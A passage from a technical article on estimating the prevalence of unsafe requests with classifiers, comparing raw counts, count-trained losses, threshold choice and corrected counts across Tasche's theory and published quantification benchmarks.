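Choosing the crossing point is still useful because ordinary training doesn't reliably put it in the right place. Forman tested classifiers on data with 20% positives and found that the raw count was most accurate when about 30% of the training data were positive. Neither matching the training mix to the test mix nor adding training data was enough to make the count accurate. A count-matched threshold solves this problem, but only at one prevalence.

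But Forman also considered moving the threshold during training to balance false positives and false negatives, five years before Esuli and Sebastiani suggested training classifiers to count. He called the idea "ill-conceived" because the balance depends on a mix of classes that may change. Tasche reached a similar but milder conclusion, that uncorrected counting can work if the classifier is count-matched and prevalence is the same or nearly the same in the new data as in the training data. He judged its potential uses to be "rather limited".

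The range of prevalence over which the raw count is close to the true rate depends on the classifier. With the middle threshold, the relative error stays within 10% as long as the true prevalence is between about 0.067% and 0.2%. That range may be wide enough for a company whose misuse rate changes slowly. With the better scorer, the error stays within 10% at any prevalence above about 0.033%, and the count is never more than about 5% too low. If misuse fell to 0.01%, however, even the better scorer's count would be 45% too high.

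None of these results depends on how the developer trained the classifier. Under prior probability shift, two classifiers with the same recall and false positive rate give the same count on average at every prevalence, even if one was trained with a counting loss and the other with an ordinary loss. For a given crossing point, a counting loss can bring counts at nearby prevalences closer to the true rate only by producing a classifier with fewer misses and fewer false alarms.

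## Which classifier gives the most accurate raw count?

Classifiers that count exactly at the same prevalence can differ in how accurate their counts remain when the misuse rate changes. In 2016, Tasche showed that, among these, an ordinary classifier with the right threshold stays closest to the truth in the ideal case where the exact probability that each item is unsafe is known. Training with a counting loss can at best produce the same classifier.

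Even the exact probability that a request is unsafe, η, is usually neither 0 nor 1, because safe and unsafe requests can look the same to a monitor. For example, a security researcher and a criminal may both ask how a piece of malware hides itself. If 30% of the requests that look like this are unsafe, η is 30% for each of them, and no classifier with the same information can tell which are unsafe. Real classifiers only estimate η, often badly, but the ideal case shows how much a counting loss could help if they estimated it well.

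### What each flag costs

Suppose a miss costs the company a and a false alarm costs b. If the company flags a request, it risks a false alarm, at an expected cost of b × (1 − η). If it lets the request pass, it risks a miss, at an expected cost of a × η. Flagging is cheaper when

η > b / (a + b)

The rule that flags exactly these requests is called the Bayes classifier. No other rule has a lower expected loss, because the Bayes classifier makes the choice with the lower expected loss for each request. Tasche cites a 1968 textbook on signal detection for this result.

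If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 1/2, which minimizes the number of errors. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold drops to 1/10.

A small invented batch of 1,000 requests shows what this does to the count.

| Group | Requests | η | Unsafe requests expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | 100 | 80% | 80 |
| Doubtful | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| Unlikely | 800 | 5% | 40 |

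The batch contains 160 unsafe requests, or 16%. When false alarms and misses count equally, the Bayes classifier flags only the likely group, so the company reports 10%. The classifier makes 20 false alarms and 80 misses, and no classifier can make fewer errors on average. To report the right total, the company needs 60 more flags, which means accepting some extra errors.

### The best use of a fixed number of flags

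Any 160 flags would give the right total. If the company flagged the likely group and 60 of the doubtful requests, chosen at random, 104 flags would be correct on average, with 56 false alarms and 56 misses. If it instead flagged the whole doubtful group and 60 of the likely requests, 88 would be correct, with 72 false alarms and 72 misses. It would report 16% either way, but flagging the requests with the highest probabilities is clearly better.

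Tasche proves that, among all classifiers that flag the same share of items, one that flags the items with the highest η has the lowest expected cost, whatever the values of a and b. He calls this property local Bayes optimality, "local" because it only compares classifiers that flag the same share.

The proof has two steps. Once the number of flags is fixed, the number of correct flags determines everything else:

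FP = flags − TP, and FN = unsafe items − TP

Each additional correct flag therefore removes one false alarm and one miss, so the best classifier has the most correct flags. The expected number of correct flags is the sum of η over the flagged items.

Any classifier can be compared with a rule that flags the same share of items by putting a threshold q on η. Items flagged only by the threshold rule have η above q, while items flagged only by the classifier have η of q or less. These two sets are the same size because both methods flag the same share of items. Replacing the classifier's set with the threshold rule's set therefore can't reduce the sum of η over the flagged items, so the threshold rule finds at least as many unsafe items.

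Among rules that flag the same number of items, the threshold rule thus has the highest recall and the lowest false positive rate, so the result applies to many measures. Kar and colleagues write both the Kullback-Leibler divergence and the Q-measure as functions of recall and the share of safe items left unflagged, so no other ranking of the items can score better on either. For F1, Ye, Chai and colleagues (2012) showed in *Optimizing F-Measures* that no classifier beats the best threshold on the true probability, and Tasche filled in steps missing from their published proof. *Binary Classification with Karmic, Threshold-Quasi-Concave Metrics* (2018) traces the general idea to David Lewis, under the name "probability thresholding principle".

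Local optimality also determines how accurate a count remains when prevalence changes. Under prior probability shift, if a classifier counts exactly at the training prevalence, its error grows linearly as prevalence moves away from that point. The error grows most slowly for the classifier with the highest recall and the lowest false positive rate. A count-matched threshold on η therefore gives an error at least as small as any of these classifiers at every other prevalence. In the invented batch, if the share of unsafe requests doubled to 32%, the company would report 25.3% by ranking requests by η and 23.4% by putting the doubtful group first.

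### Where to put the threshold

Once the ranking is fixed, only the threshold is left to choose. Tasche examines three criteria: the smallest worst-case error, an exact count on the training data, and the highest Q-measure.

A developer who has no idea how common misuse will be might want to minimize the worst-case error in the raw count. As a share of traffic, that error is the larger of the false positive rate and the miss rate. Lowering the threshold raises the false positive rate and reduces the miss rate, so the worst-case error is smallest where the two rates are equal. This threshold gives the minimax classifier. Forman used the same threshold in one of his methods, but he then corrected the count.

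The guarantee is weak when misuse is rare. When the false positive rate f equals the miss rate, the formula for the crossing point gives f / (f + f), or one half, so the count is exact only if half of all requests are unsafe. If a very good monitor got both rates down to 2% and the true misuse rate were 0.1%, the company would report about 2.1%. That is within the guaranteed two percentage points but about 21 times the true rate.

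The count-matched threshold instead gives an exact count when prevalence is the same as in training. Tasche calls the resulting classifier "locally best". A developer can identify it by comparing its recall with its precision, the share of flags that are correct. *A Bayesian Approach for Accurate Classification-Based Aggregates* (2019) notes that the raw count is unbiased exactly when the two are equal. In the invented batch, both are 65%.

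Sometimes no threshold gives the exact total. The doubtful requests all have the same η, so the company can reach 160 flags only by picking some of them at random. Tasche assumes a matching threshold exists, which is reasonable for fine-grained scores but less so for a monitor that rates requests from 1 to 10. For other performance measures, simulations in *Online Classification with Complex Metrics* (2016) suggest that a randomised classifier can be best when many items share the same probability.

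The Q-measure, which Barranquero and colleagues proposed, combines recall with a score for the total. For a given number of flags, the score for the total is fixed, so the classifier with the highest recall scores best, and this is again a threshold on η. As a developer lowers the threshold from the top, recall and the score for the total both improve until the count is right. Beyond that point, recall keeps improving but the score for the total gets worse. The best classifier under the Q-measure therefore never undercounts on the training data, but it overcounts if the gain in recall from one more flag outweighs the loss in the score for the total, which depends on β.

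Tasche slightly changed the score for the total so that it falls to zero for the worst undercount as well as the worst overcount. The change doesn't affect which classifier is best, and when unsafe items are the minority, it affects only the scores of classifiers that undercount.

### An example with normal scores

Tasche illustrates the theory with a simple model in which each item has one score. Scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0 for safe items and 2 for unsafe items, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. In the training data, 25% of items are unsafe. A randomly chosen unsafe item has a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one 92% of the time.

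By Bayes' theorem, an item with score x is unsafe with probability

η(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(2 + ln 3 − 2x))

Since the probability η rises with the score x, a threshold on η is equivalent to a threshold on x. The probability reaches 1/2 at x = (2 + ln 3) / 2, or about 1.55, so a classifier with its threshold there makes the fewest errors.

Tasche shows his results as curves, but anyone can calculate the underlying numbers from the model. (His printed formulas for recall and the false positive rate give the share of scores below the cut, where he means the share above it.)

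| Rule | Cut | η at the cut | Recall | False positive rate | Reported at 5% | Reported at 25% | Reported at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest errors | 1.55 | 50% | 67.4% | 6.1% | 9.1% | 21.4% | 36.7% |
| Count-matched | 1.36 | 41% | 73.9% | 8.7% | 12.0% | 25.0% | 41.3% |
| Best Q-measure, β = 1 | 1.06 | 27% | 82.6% | 14.5% | 17.9% | 31.5% | 48.5% |
| Minimax | 1.00 | 25% | 84.1% | 15.9% | 19.3% | 32.9% | 50.0% |

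At the training prevalence of 25%, the classifier with the fewest errors undercounts and the minimax classifier overcounts. The count-matched classifier gets the count right and mislabels 13.0% of items, only slightly more than the minimum of 12.7%. With β = 1, the classifier with the best Q-measure gives a count of 31.5%, close to the minimax classifier's. With β = 2, the value Barranquero and colleagues recommended, the count-matched classifier has the best Q-measure, as it does for any β above about 1.49.

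Every cut in the table is also a Bayes classifier for some weighting of misses against false alarms. The count-matched cut, at a probability of 41%, is the best one if a miss counts about one and a half times as much as a false alarm. A developer who could estimate η well would get the same classifier from ordinary training by giving misses that much more weight. The cut at 1.00 corresponds to a probability of 25%, the training prevalence. It maximises the average of recall and the share of safe items left unflagged, and in this symmetrical example it is also the minimax cut.

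The count-matched classifier's raw count becomes inaccurate when prevalence changes a lot. If 5% of items are unsafe, it reports 12.0%, and if half are unsafe, it reports 41.3%. Below about 20% prevalence, the classifier built to make the fewest errors gives a closer count than the count-matched one (9.1% when the true rate is 5%). It tends to undercount, so excess false alarms inflate its count less. Above about 35%, the classifier with β = 1 is closer. The count-matched classifier is the most accurate of the four only between about 20% and 35%.

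### The same scorer at 0.1%

The unsafe share of a misuse monitor's traffic is usually far below 25%. The next table uses the same normal scores, but with 0.1% of the items unsafe, both in the training data and in a batch of a million requests.

| Rule | Flags | Correct flags | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest errors | 11 | 7 | 0.001% |
| Count-matched | 1,000 | 129 | 0.1% |
| Best Q-measure, β = 2 | 76,000 | 714 | 7.6% |
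| Minimax | 159,000 | 841 | 15.9% |

The classifier with the fewest errors now finds almost nothing, because very few requests are more likely to be unsafe than safe. The classifier that scores best on the Q-measure with β = 2 used to give an exact count, but now gives one that is 76 times too high. Because this is the best possible classifier under that measure, the error doesn't come from poor training. A developer would have to raise β above about 60 to make the exact count optimal again.

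The count-matched classifier gives the right rate, but only because its 871 false alarms cancel its 871 misses. If misuse doubled to 0.2%, its estimate would be 0.113%, so a 100% increase would look like 13%. This scorer is much weaker than the one used for the strict, middle and wide thresholds. A better scorer would narrow all of these gaps, but no choice of threshold can make up for information missing from the scores.

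### Resetting the threshold after each count

For almost any prevalence, some threshold on η gives the right raw count, but a developer needs to know the prevalence to find that threshold. In 2009, Xue and Weiss proposed CDE-Iterate, a method for cases where the prevalence is unknown. The developer counts the flags, treats the result as the true prevalence, retrains the classifier with costs that suit that prevalence, and counts again. The count should settle after enough rounds.

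Tasche (2017), in *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift*, replaced the retraining with the ideal threshold for each round and proved that the count settles. But in general it doesn't settle at the true rate, even under prior probability shift. In the normal example, if the training data are 25% unsafe and the new batch is 5% unsafe, the successive counts are 9.1%, 3.7%, 1.7% and 0.9%, and keep falling towards zero. This happens because each round uses the threshold that makes the fewest errors at the estimated prevalence. That threshold soon flags fewer items than are actually unsafe, so the next estimate is lower and the next threshold stricter.

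Tasche argues that any method of estimating prevalence should at least be Fisher consistent, meaning that it would return exactly the right answer if given data on the entire population. He says methods that aren't Fisher consistent aren't worth considering, because more data can't fix them. CDE-Iterate isn't Fisher consistent under prior probability shift. Neither is an ordinary raw count with a fixed threshold, since it is right at only one prevalence.

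### What a counting loss can change in practice

If a developer knew η for every item, training to count would change the threshold but not the ranking. Any score that puts the items in the same order as η would work just as well. Ye and colleagues proved this for F-measures, and Tasche's argument also uses only the order.

Some errors in the probabilities are therefore harmless. In one set of simulations, *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (2025) adds the same constant to the log-odds of every prediction, which makes the probabilities all too high or all too low. Several methods of estimating prevalence get worse as the constant grows. But the order of the items stays the same, so a developer who used the shifted predictions to set a count-matched threshold on labelled data would still flag the same items.

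Every real classifier ranks some items in the wrong order. Tasche says that developers can't estimate η accurately in most applications, and his 2017 paper explains why. They have to learn the probabilities from a limited sample, which is hard when each item has many features. A simple model such as logistic regression makes this easier, but its assumptions may fit the data poorly.

Under those conditions, a different loss can produce a different ranking, possibly a better one. Suppose a model scores requests by a weighted sum of their words, and no set of weights ranks both malware and fraud correctly. The choice of loss then affects which requests the model ranks wrongly. An ordinary loss counts every labelled request, including many far from the threshold. A loss that depends on the final labels puts more weight on requests near the threshold, where a change in ranking can change the label.

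Ye and colleagues tested this for F1. They generated artificial data with ten features, half of it positive, and trained logistic regression on 1,000 examples, once in the ordinary way and once on an approximation of F1. Each time, they then chose the threshold with the best F1. When the model suited the data, ordinary training scored 97.9% and training on F1 scored 97.6%, both about as high as any classifier could. They then shifted all the data far from the origin, which they say left the model unable to represent the probabilities well. Ordinary training fell to 89.3%, while training on F1 still reached 96.9%.

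A more flexible model doesn't always help. When Ye and colleagues also gave the model the squares and products of the features, the score from ordinary training rose to 96.1% on the shifted data. But on the original data it dropped by almost two points, because the model had many more weights to learn from the same 1,000 examples. With 100 features instead of ten, the drop was more than six points.

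The differences were much smaller on real text. Ye and colleagues used a collection of Reuters news stories with about 9,600 training documents. The scores are averages over topics.

| Logistic regression | F1, all 90 topics | F1, seven most common topics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, threshold 1/2 | 35.8% | 75.5% |
| Ordinary training, best threshold | 36.6% | 75.9% |
| Trained on F1, best threshold | 37.3% | 76.5% |

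Across all topics, training on F1 scored 0.7 points higher than moving the threshold, and on the common topics it scored 0.6 points higher. On four other data sets, neither method was consistently better. These results make it plausible that a special loss helps a lot when the model is badly wrong and only a little when it is roughly right, but they don't show how a counting loss would perform, because F1 doesn't measure counting error.

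Accurate counting is harder when unsafe requests are rare. The theoretical guarantees in Ye and colleagues' paper require more data as positives become scarcer. If 0.1% of requests are unsafe, a random sample of 10,000 contains about ten of them, which is too few to learn a good ranking or set a reliable count-matched threshold. The number of unsafe requests in the sample would typically vary by about three, so a threshold that matched the sample perfectly could easily give a count that is a third too high or too low. A classifier trained with a counting loss on the same sample has the same problem.

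A better ranking helps in other ways than through the raw count. Tasche (2021), in *Minimising quantifier variance under prior probability shift*, asked whether an accurate classifier is worth the effort if only the total matters. He studied the maximum likelihood estimate, which finds the prevalence that best explains all the scores in a batch and doesn't count flags at all. Its variance for large samples is

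q² (1 − q)² / (n × variance of η)

where q is the prevalence in the batch, n is the number of items and η is the probability at that prevalence. The more a classifier's probabilities spread out towards 0 and 1, the more precise the estimate. With normal scores, a prevalence of 20% and 100 items, the standard deviation is 10.2 percentage points if the means are 1 apart, 5.7 if they are 2 apart and 4.6 if they are 3 apart. Tasche stresses that the result applies only when both the training data and the batch are large. But it suggests that effort spent on separating safe from unsafe items benefits the total too, whichever way a developer estimates it.

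### Where the theory stops

Tasche's two conditions for uncorrected counting, a count-matched classifier and a nearly unchanged prevalence, make the method useful only in a narrow range of cases. Prevalence has to change enough to be worth measuring again, but not so much that the errors no longer balance. He also warned that a classifier that maximises the Q-measure may not be count-matched.

The theory covers only two classes. A company that asks separately whether each request involves malware and whether it involves fraud can apply the theory to each question. If every request instead gets exactly one of several labels, there is no single ranking with a single threshold, and Tasche doesn't cover that case.

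He also analyzes whole populations, so his results leave out the chance errors of finite samples. Lecestre (2025) has since derived finite-sample error bounds for maximum likelihood estimates, in *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification*, but these bounds don't apply to raw counts.

Chance can matter more than usual in misuse data, because one person may send hundreds of similar requests. In *On the Bayes-optimality of F-measure Maximizers*, Waegeman, Dembczyński and colleagues (2013) show that methods for maximising F1 can do very badly if they treat labels as independent when they aren't. They consider independence a natural assumption in ordinary two-class problems, but it is less natural for 200 variants of one attacker's prompt, because a classifier will probably flag nearly all of them or nearly none. Ranking by η is still best on average, but the count in any one month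 could be far from that average.

Prior probability shift is the most restrictive assumption. Tasche's analysis of how the count behaves in new data relies on recall and the false positive rate staying the same. He had good reason to assume this when examining the Q-measure, because Barranquero and colleagues had also assumed it and built their test sets to satisfy it. Milli and colleagues also tested their trees under prior probability shift, but Tasche found their results less controversial because the trees did better with a correction.

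He left Esuli and Sebastiani's method out of the analysis. They had used natural data without saying what kind of change they expected, and he thought their results might depend on their choice of support vector machines. The omission is significant because they argue against correction on the grounds that recall and the false positive rate change, and a theory that holds both rates fixed can't be used to test that argument.

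## Have classifiers trained to count done better in experiments?

Classifiers trained to count have often estimated totals more accurately than ordinary classifiers with default settings, but they haven't clearly beaten ordinary classifiers whose settings researchers chose to make the total accurate. In most of the large tests, the best corrected counts were more accurate than both. How far to trust these results depends on how the experimenters built their test sets, especially how much they let prevalence vary.

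### The first results

The best evidence for training to count still comes from Esuli and Sebastiani's own experiment, in which their divergence-trained classifier had smaller errors than ten alternatives. It estimated the share of news stories on each of 99 topics in each week of the following year, which made 5,148 test sets of about 15,200 stories each.

The other two early papers support the idea less. Barranquero and colleagues found mostly insignificant differences, and Milli and colleagues' trees did better with a correction.

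*Tweet Sentiment Quantification* points out, crediting Card and Smith, that prevalence had hardly changed since training in the vast majority of the news experiment's 5,148 test sets. This is a reason to discount the result, because a method that ignores the new data and repeats the training prevalence would probably do well on such tests too, and might even come first. Tasche expected uncorrected counting to work when prevalence is nearly unchanged, so Esuli and Sebastiani's result fits his theory. But a test with so little change can't show whether a method would detect a rise in misuse.

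### Natural and artificial test sets

Researchers have mostly responded by deleting test items at random to change the prevalence, as Forman did. This is called the artificial-prevalence protocol. Esuli and Sebastiani used the natural-prevalence protocol, which leaves the test data unchanged.

The choice of test samples can change the results completely. In 2016, Gao and Sebastiani compared eight methods on 11 collections of tweets, with one natural test set for each. Because each test set yields only one estimate, *Tweet Sentiment Quantification*, which Sebastiani co-wrote, likens this to testing a classifier on 11 documents. That paper repeated the 2016 comparison with artificial prevalences and 5,775 times as many experiments, and its results were "dramatically different".

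Esuli and Sebastiani had objected that artificial test sets can have prevalences that rarely occur in practice. A more important problem for the dispute over correction is that random deletion keeps recall and the false positive rate steady, as the adjusted count requires. In the natural news data, by contrast, average recall fell between the training stories and the later ones. Artificial tests therefore favor corrected counts, while natural tests favor raw counts when prevalence changes little.

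### The largest comparison

The largest test by far used artificial prevalences. *A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods* (final version 2025) compares 24 methods on 40 data sets, ranging from credit applications and spam to mushrooms and video games. Its training sets contained between 5% and 90% positives, and its test sets between 0% and 90%. Each method made 2,880 estimates per data set, with ten random draws for each combination of training prevalence, test prevalence and one of four ways of dividing the data between training and testing.

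The table shows the average errors for two-class problems, as the distance in percentage points between the estimated and true prevalence. These figures are half the published ones because the benchmark adds the errors for positives and negatives, which are always equal. The last column instead shows a version of the divergence that runs from 0 to 1 and penalises methods that overlook a rare class.

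| Classifier | Correction | Average error (points) | Normalised divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logistic regression | None | 26 | 0.30 |
| Support vector machine trained on the divergence | None | 21 | 0.16 |
| Support vector machine trained on the Q-measure | None | 29 | 0.30 |
| Quantification forest | None | 27 | 0.30 |
| Nearest neighbours with reweighting | None | 15 | 0.08 |
| Quantification forest | Adjusted count | 14 | 0.17 |
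| Ordinary logistic regression | Adjusted count | 16 | 0.25 |
| Ordinary logistic regression | Median sweep | 4 | 0.04 |

The classifier trained on the divergence had a smaller error than the ordinary raw count on 32 of the 40 data sets and tied on one. Training on the Q-measure made no consistent difference, with a smaller error on 20 data sets and a larger one on 19. The quantification forest did no better than logistic regression until the experimenters corrected its count. The correction roughly halved its error, which supports what Milli and colleagues had found.

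Correcting an ordinary classifier's count worked much better, but how reliably depended on the correction method. The median sweep, which corrects the count at many thresholds and takes the middle result, beat the divergence-trained classifier on 39 data sets. The one exception was a set of nursery school applications that logistic regression could sort almost perfectly, which left little to correct. The basic adjusted count was less dependable. It lost to the divergence-trained classifier on ten data sets, and on one, where the task was to determine who won a computer game, its estimates were off by 54 points on average.

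A nearest-neighbour classifier gave the most accurate uncorrected count, ahead of both count-trained support vector machines. It labels an item from the ten most similar training items, giving less weight to those from the majority class. It uses no counting loss, and the weighting mainly makes it more likely to choose the rarer class, much as moving a threshold would.

These errors are very large for measurement methods, and the benchmark's design explains a good part of them. Across its 72 pairs of training and test prevalences, the two differ by an average of 35 points. Always reporting the training prevalence would therefore give an average error of 35 points, so the ordinary raw count, with an error of 26 points, was only somewhat better than ignoring the test data. Few companies would expect their misuse rate to go from 5% to 70%.

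The support vector machines were also at a disadvantage because the experimenters used a fixed setting for how closely to fit the training data, and lowered it for large training sets because training was otherwise slow. On a data set of football players, both count-trained machines were off by about 60 points, far worse than repeating the training prevalence would be on average. That error looks more like a failure of training than evidence against the losses.

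### When prevalence moves less

The benchmark also groups its results by the size of the change in prevalence. All methods generally got worse as the change grew, and classifiers that count by labelling items worsened most, especially the quantification forests. But the ranking of most methods changed little. When the change was small, the best method was again a corrected one, which averages the classifier's probabilities and then corrects that average.

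This doesn't refute Tasche's suggestion that raw counts can work if prevalence barely moves, because the benchmark's "small" changes include anything under 20 percentage points. A rise from 1% to 10% is in this group, as is a rise from 5% to 20%. Only six of the 72 pairs keep prevalence the same, so the results for the whole group don't show how well raw counts would work if misuse rose from 0.1% to 0.12%.

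The ordinary raw count also failed Tasche's other condition, because nobody had matched the classifier's threshold to the count. The benchmark therefore shows that an ordinary classifier with its usual threshold counts badly when prevalence changes a lot. It didn't test the simplest remedy, which is to match the threshold to the count.

Many monitors sort requests into several categories, so results for more than two classes are also relevant. The experimenters couldn't run the count-trained support vector machines on these problems. With three to five classes, neither a counting loss nor the simplest correction helped much. The summed errors were 0.70 for the ordinary raw count, 0.64 for the quantification forest, 0.71 for the basic adjusted count and 0.24 for the best method.

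### Choosing the settings by counting error

Moreo and Sebastiani (2020), in *Re-Assessing the "Classify and Count" Quantification Method*, argued that researchers had been outperforming a weak baseline. In most earlier papers, the ordinary classifier ran on default settings or on settings chosen for accuracy, or the paper didn't say how the settings were chosen. Moreo and Sebastiani list the 2015 papers on the divergence and on the Q-measure among those that used defaults, and admit to the same fault themselves ("we too plead guilty").

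Their own experiments used reviews of films from IMDB, Kindle e-readers and Harry Potter books, each labelled positive or negative. The training data was 50%, 92% and 98% positive, respectively. They set aside 40% of it and drew ten batches of 500 reviews from that portion at each prevalence of positive reviews from 0% to 100%, in steps of 5 points. For each classifier, they kept the settings with the smallest average counting error on these batches. The final test had the same design but used separate reviews and 100 batches at each prevalence.

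The table gives the average error in percentage points. Unless it says otherwise, the settings are those with the lowest absolute counting error.

| Method | IMDB | Kindle | Harry Potter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary support vector machine, default settings | 6.5 | 30.5 | 47.1 |
| The same, settings chosen for accuracy | 5.9 | 24.5 | 40.1 |
| The same, settings chosen for counting | 6.5 | 10.0 | 11.9 |
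| Ordinary logistic regression | 6.2 | 9.4 | 11.0 |
| Support vector machine trained on the divergence | 6.4 | 12.2 | 18.5 |
| The same, trained on the normalised divergence | 6.5 | 8.5 | 12.1 |
| The same, trained on absolute error | 6.0 | 15.9 | 21.9 |
| The same, trained on the Q-measure | 6.4 | 20.8 | 38.6 |
| Logistic regression, adjusted count | 1.8 | 6.5 | 9.2 |
| Logistic regression, maximum likelihood | 1.4 | 4.8 | 4.2 |

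On the unbalanced collections, choosing the settings by counting error cut the ordinary machine's error by two-thirds or more. After that, it matched or beat nearly all of the count-trained machines. Only the one trained on the normalised divergence did about as well, with a slightly smaller error on the Kindle reviews and a slightly larger one on the Harry Potter reviews. On the balanced IMDB data, neither the loss nor the settings made much difference.

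Moreo and Sebastiani conclude that simple counting and its variants come close to the state of the art when their settings are properly tuned. This is truer of the variants than of the raw count. With logistic regression as the classifier for both methods, the raw count still had two to four times the error of the maximum likelihood estimate.

### What the better settings changed

Knowing which setting reduced the errors would help show whether a new loss is needed. For the support vector machine and logistic regression, Moreo and Sebastiani could choose how closely the classifier fitted its training data and whether mistakes on the rarer class should weigh more. The settings they tried for random forests and naive Bayes included no such weight, and the errors of these classifiers on the Harry Potter reviews stayed at 50 points, which is what a classifier would get by calling every review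 positive.

Moreo and Sebastiani also tested a neural network that always gave the two classes equal weight. On the Kindle reviews, its error was only 8.7 points with default settings, and choosing the settings by counting error made it slightly worse. These results suggest that most of the improvement came from weighting the classes, though Moreo and Sebastiani didn't test that separately. They do observe that a classifier counts reasonably well if its errors aren't biased towards either class, and offer this as a possible reason why the balanced data needed no special treatment.

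The count-trained machines couldn't use this option because the SVMperf software doesn't offer it. A classifier trained for an exact total on reviews that are 98% positive should count correctly at about 98%, but this test scored it at every prevalence from 0% to 100%. An evenly spread test favors a classifier that counts accurately near 50%, even if the prevalence in its training data is far from 50%. The comparison therefore doesn't show which classifier would count best near the training prevalence.

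A developer who wants to choose settings by counting error also needs practice batches with prevalences likely to occur in the monitored traffic, rather than the researchers' evenly spaced ones. Suppose a classifier misses 12% of positives and wrongly flags 12% of negatives. Its raw count is off by 12 percentage points when a batch has no positives or only positives, and exact when half are positive. Across evenly spaced prevalences, the error averages about 6 points, similar to that of the tuned classifiers on the IMDB reviews. But if 0.1% of requests were unsafe, the classifier would flag about 12%.

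*A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods* includes a direct reply to Moreo and Sebastiani. The reply uses data from LeQua 2022, a public competition on counting positive Amazon reviews. Entrants received 5,000 labelled reviews and 1,000 practice batches of 250 reviews, for which they knew the share of positives but not the individual labels. Choosing the classifier's settings to minimize the error in its counts on these batches greatly improved the raw counts, but they were still less accurate than almost every other method with default settings.

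Despite this exchange, both studies found that choosing settings by counting error improves raw counts a good deal, and that the best corrected counts are still better. They also agree that accuracy is a poor basis for choosing settings. On the benchmark's 24 smaller data sets, choosing logistic regression's settings for accuracy improved the raw count but nearly doubled the median sweep's average error, from 6 to 12 points. *A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods* recommends that anyone with time to adjust the settings choose them by counting error.

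### Networks trained on whole batches

A neural network can take training for the total further than a support vector machine can. It takes in a whole batch and outputs a rate, without labelling individual items and adding up the labels. The developer draws many batches from labelled data, each with a known mix of classes, and trains the network to bring its estimates close to the true rates. Such a network has no raw count to report, so it isn't a count-trained classifier in the usual sense.

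QuaNet, which Esuli, Moreo and Sebastiani introduced in 2018, still relies on an ordinary classifier. It takes the classifier's scores for a batch in order, along with a numerical summary of each document, and combines what it learns from them with the results of five simpler counting methods, some corrected and some not. In Moreo and Sebastiani's tests, it was off by 2.7 points on the IMDB reviews, 7.0 on the Kindle reviews and 21.0 on the Harry Potter reviews. The maximum likelihood estimate, one of those five methods, was more accurate on all three, and even the raw count from logistic regression was more accurate on the Harry Potter reviews.

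Newer networks have done better against simple methods. Kabir, Mithila and colleagues (2026), in *Class-Conditioned Gaussian Mixture Modeling for Imbalanced Time Series Quantification*, built one for recordings from wearable sensors. It turns each short recording into a list of numbers between 0 and 1, and represents each class by 64 bell-shaped clusters of these lists. It then measures how well the recordings fit each cluster, averages the results over the batch, and converts the averages into an estimate of each class's share. Earlier networks used one set of clusters for all classes, which Kabir and colleagues say made them insensitive to rare classes.

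One of their three data sets comes from smartwatches, and the task is to estimate what share of the recordings show a fall. The average relative error over the classes was 0.52 for the raw count, 0.48 for the adjusted count and 0.26 for an earlier network that also takes in whole batches. The new network had a lower error than all three, and it also did best on muscle signals and on everyday activities such as walking.

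The test suited training on the total, which appeared to win clearly. Each batch contained just 20 recordings, so a single mislabelled recording moved the rate from a raw count by 5 percentage points, and a correction would enlarge that error. The experimenters also built the training and test batches in the same way, so the network had practised on the kinds of mix it was tested on. The comparison provides little evidence about batches of a million requests, where chance matters far less.

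Rare misuse would make such a network hard to train. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a batch needs 1,000 requests to contain one unsafe request on average. A developer with 50 labelled unsafe requests would have to keep reusing them, and the network might learn to recognise those 50 instead of misuse in general. Kabir and colleagues' network also learns without labels for individual items and outputs only a rate, so a company that used one like it would still need a separate monitor to decide which requests to block or review.

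### Tests close to content moderation

Almost none of this research concerns harmful content. Tessa, Moreo and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Quantifying Feature Importance for Online Content Moderation* that nobody had yet published an application of quantification to monitoring online content. Their own study comes close. It covers 16,828 users affected by Reddit's "Great Ban" of 2020, which closed many communities at once, and estimates how many became more or less active, toxic or varied in where they posted.

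Tessa and colleagues wanted to find out which of 753 facts about a user help predict changes in a group's behaviour. They trained their system on between 500 and 8,000 users and tested it on 1,000 artificial batches of 500. They sorted each kind of change into five levels, from a large decrease to a large increase, and drew the mix of levels at random, so each level's share averaged 20%. They dismissed simple counting in advance as naive, and they estimated rates of behaviour change, so the study can't settle how well a classifier trained to count would measure rule-breaking.

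### How rare were the positives?

The lowest prevalence above zero in the 40-data-set benchmark was 1%. Moreo and Sebastiani tested no prevalence between 0% and 5%, and Kabir and colleagues couldn't have tested one with batches of 20. The news data are a partial exception because natural test sets keep rare topics at their actual prevalence, but a topic with a prevalence of 0.1% would have only about 15 stories a week.

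At such rates, the average errors in these studies mean very little. The median sweep was the most accurate method in the benchmark on this measure, but its error of about 4 points is more than 40 times a misuse rate of 0.1%. A monitor that always reported zero would be off by 0.1 points. The median sweep's error may well be much smaller when positives are rare, but the published averages don't separate those cases.

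Moreo and Sebastiani report relative errors, which are the closest thing to a test on very rare classes. They average these errors over the two classes and add a small constant so that the result is defined when a class is absent.

| Method | IMDB | Kindle | Harry Potter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, raw count | 5.7 | 7.1 | 10.3 |
| Support vector machine trained on the normalised divergence | 5.9 | 6.7 | 9.6 |
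| Logistic regression, adjusted count | 0.9 | 2.9 | 5.8 |
| Logistic regression, maximum likelihood | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.2 |

A classifier that is off by only 6 points can have an average error of 5.7 times the true value because nearly all of that error comes from batches in which every review is positive or every review is negative. One class is missing from each of these batches, so false positives for that class make the relative error very large. For the classifier with error rates of 12%, these two mixes alone would bring the average over all 21 mixes to about 5.7.

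The table therefore mostly shows how well each method detects that a class is absent. Training on the normalised divergence helped slightly on the two unbalanced collections, but left the count with nearly the same false positive floor as ordinary logistic regression. Both corrections lowered that floor, and the maximum likelihood estimate lowered it the most. The corrections work best when the false positive rate is stable. It was stable here because the test sets were artificial, but it may vary more in a company's traffic.

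## Is it better to correct the count of an ordinary classifier?

The simplest correction, the adjusted count, follows from the formula for the raw count:

p̂ = f + (r − f) × p

As before, p is the true prevalence, p̂ is the share of requests flagged, r is the recall and f is the false positive rate. A developer who knows r and f can solve for p:

p = (p̂ − f) / (r − f)

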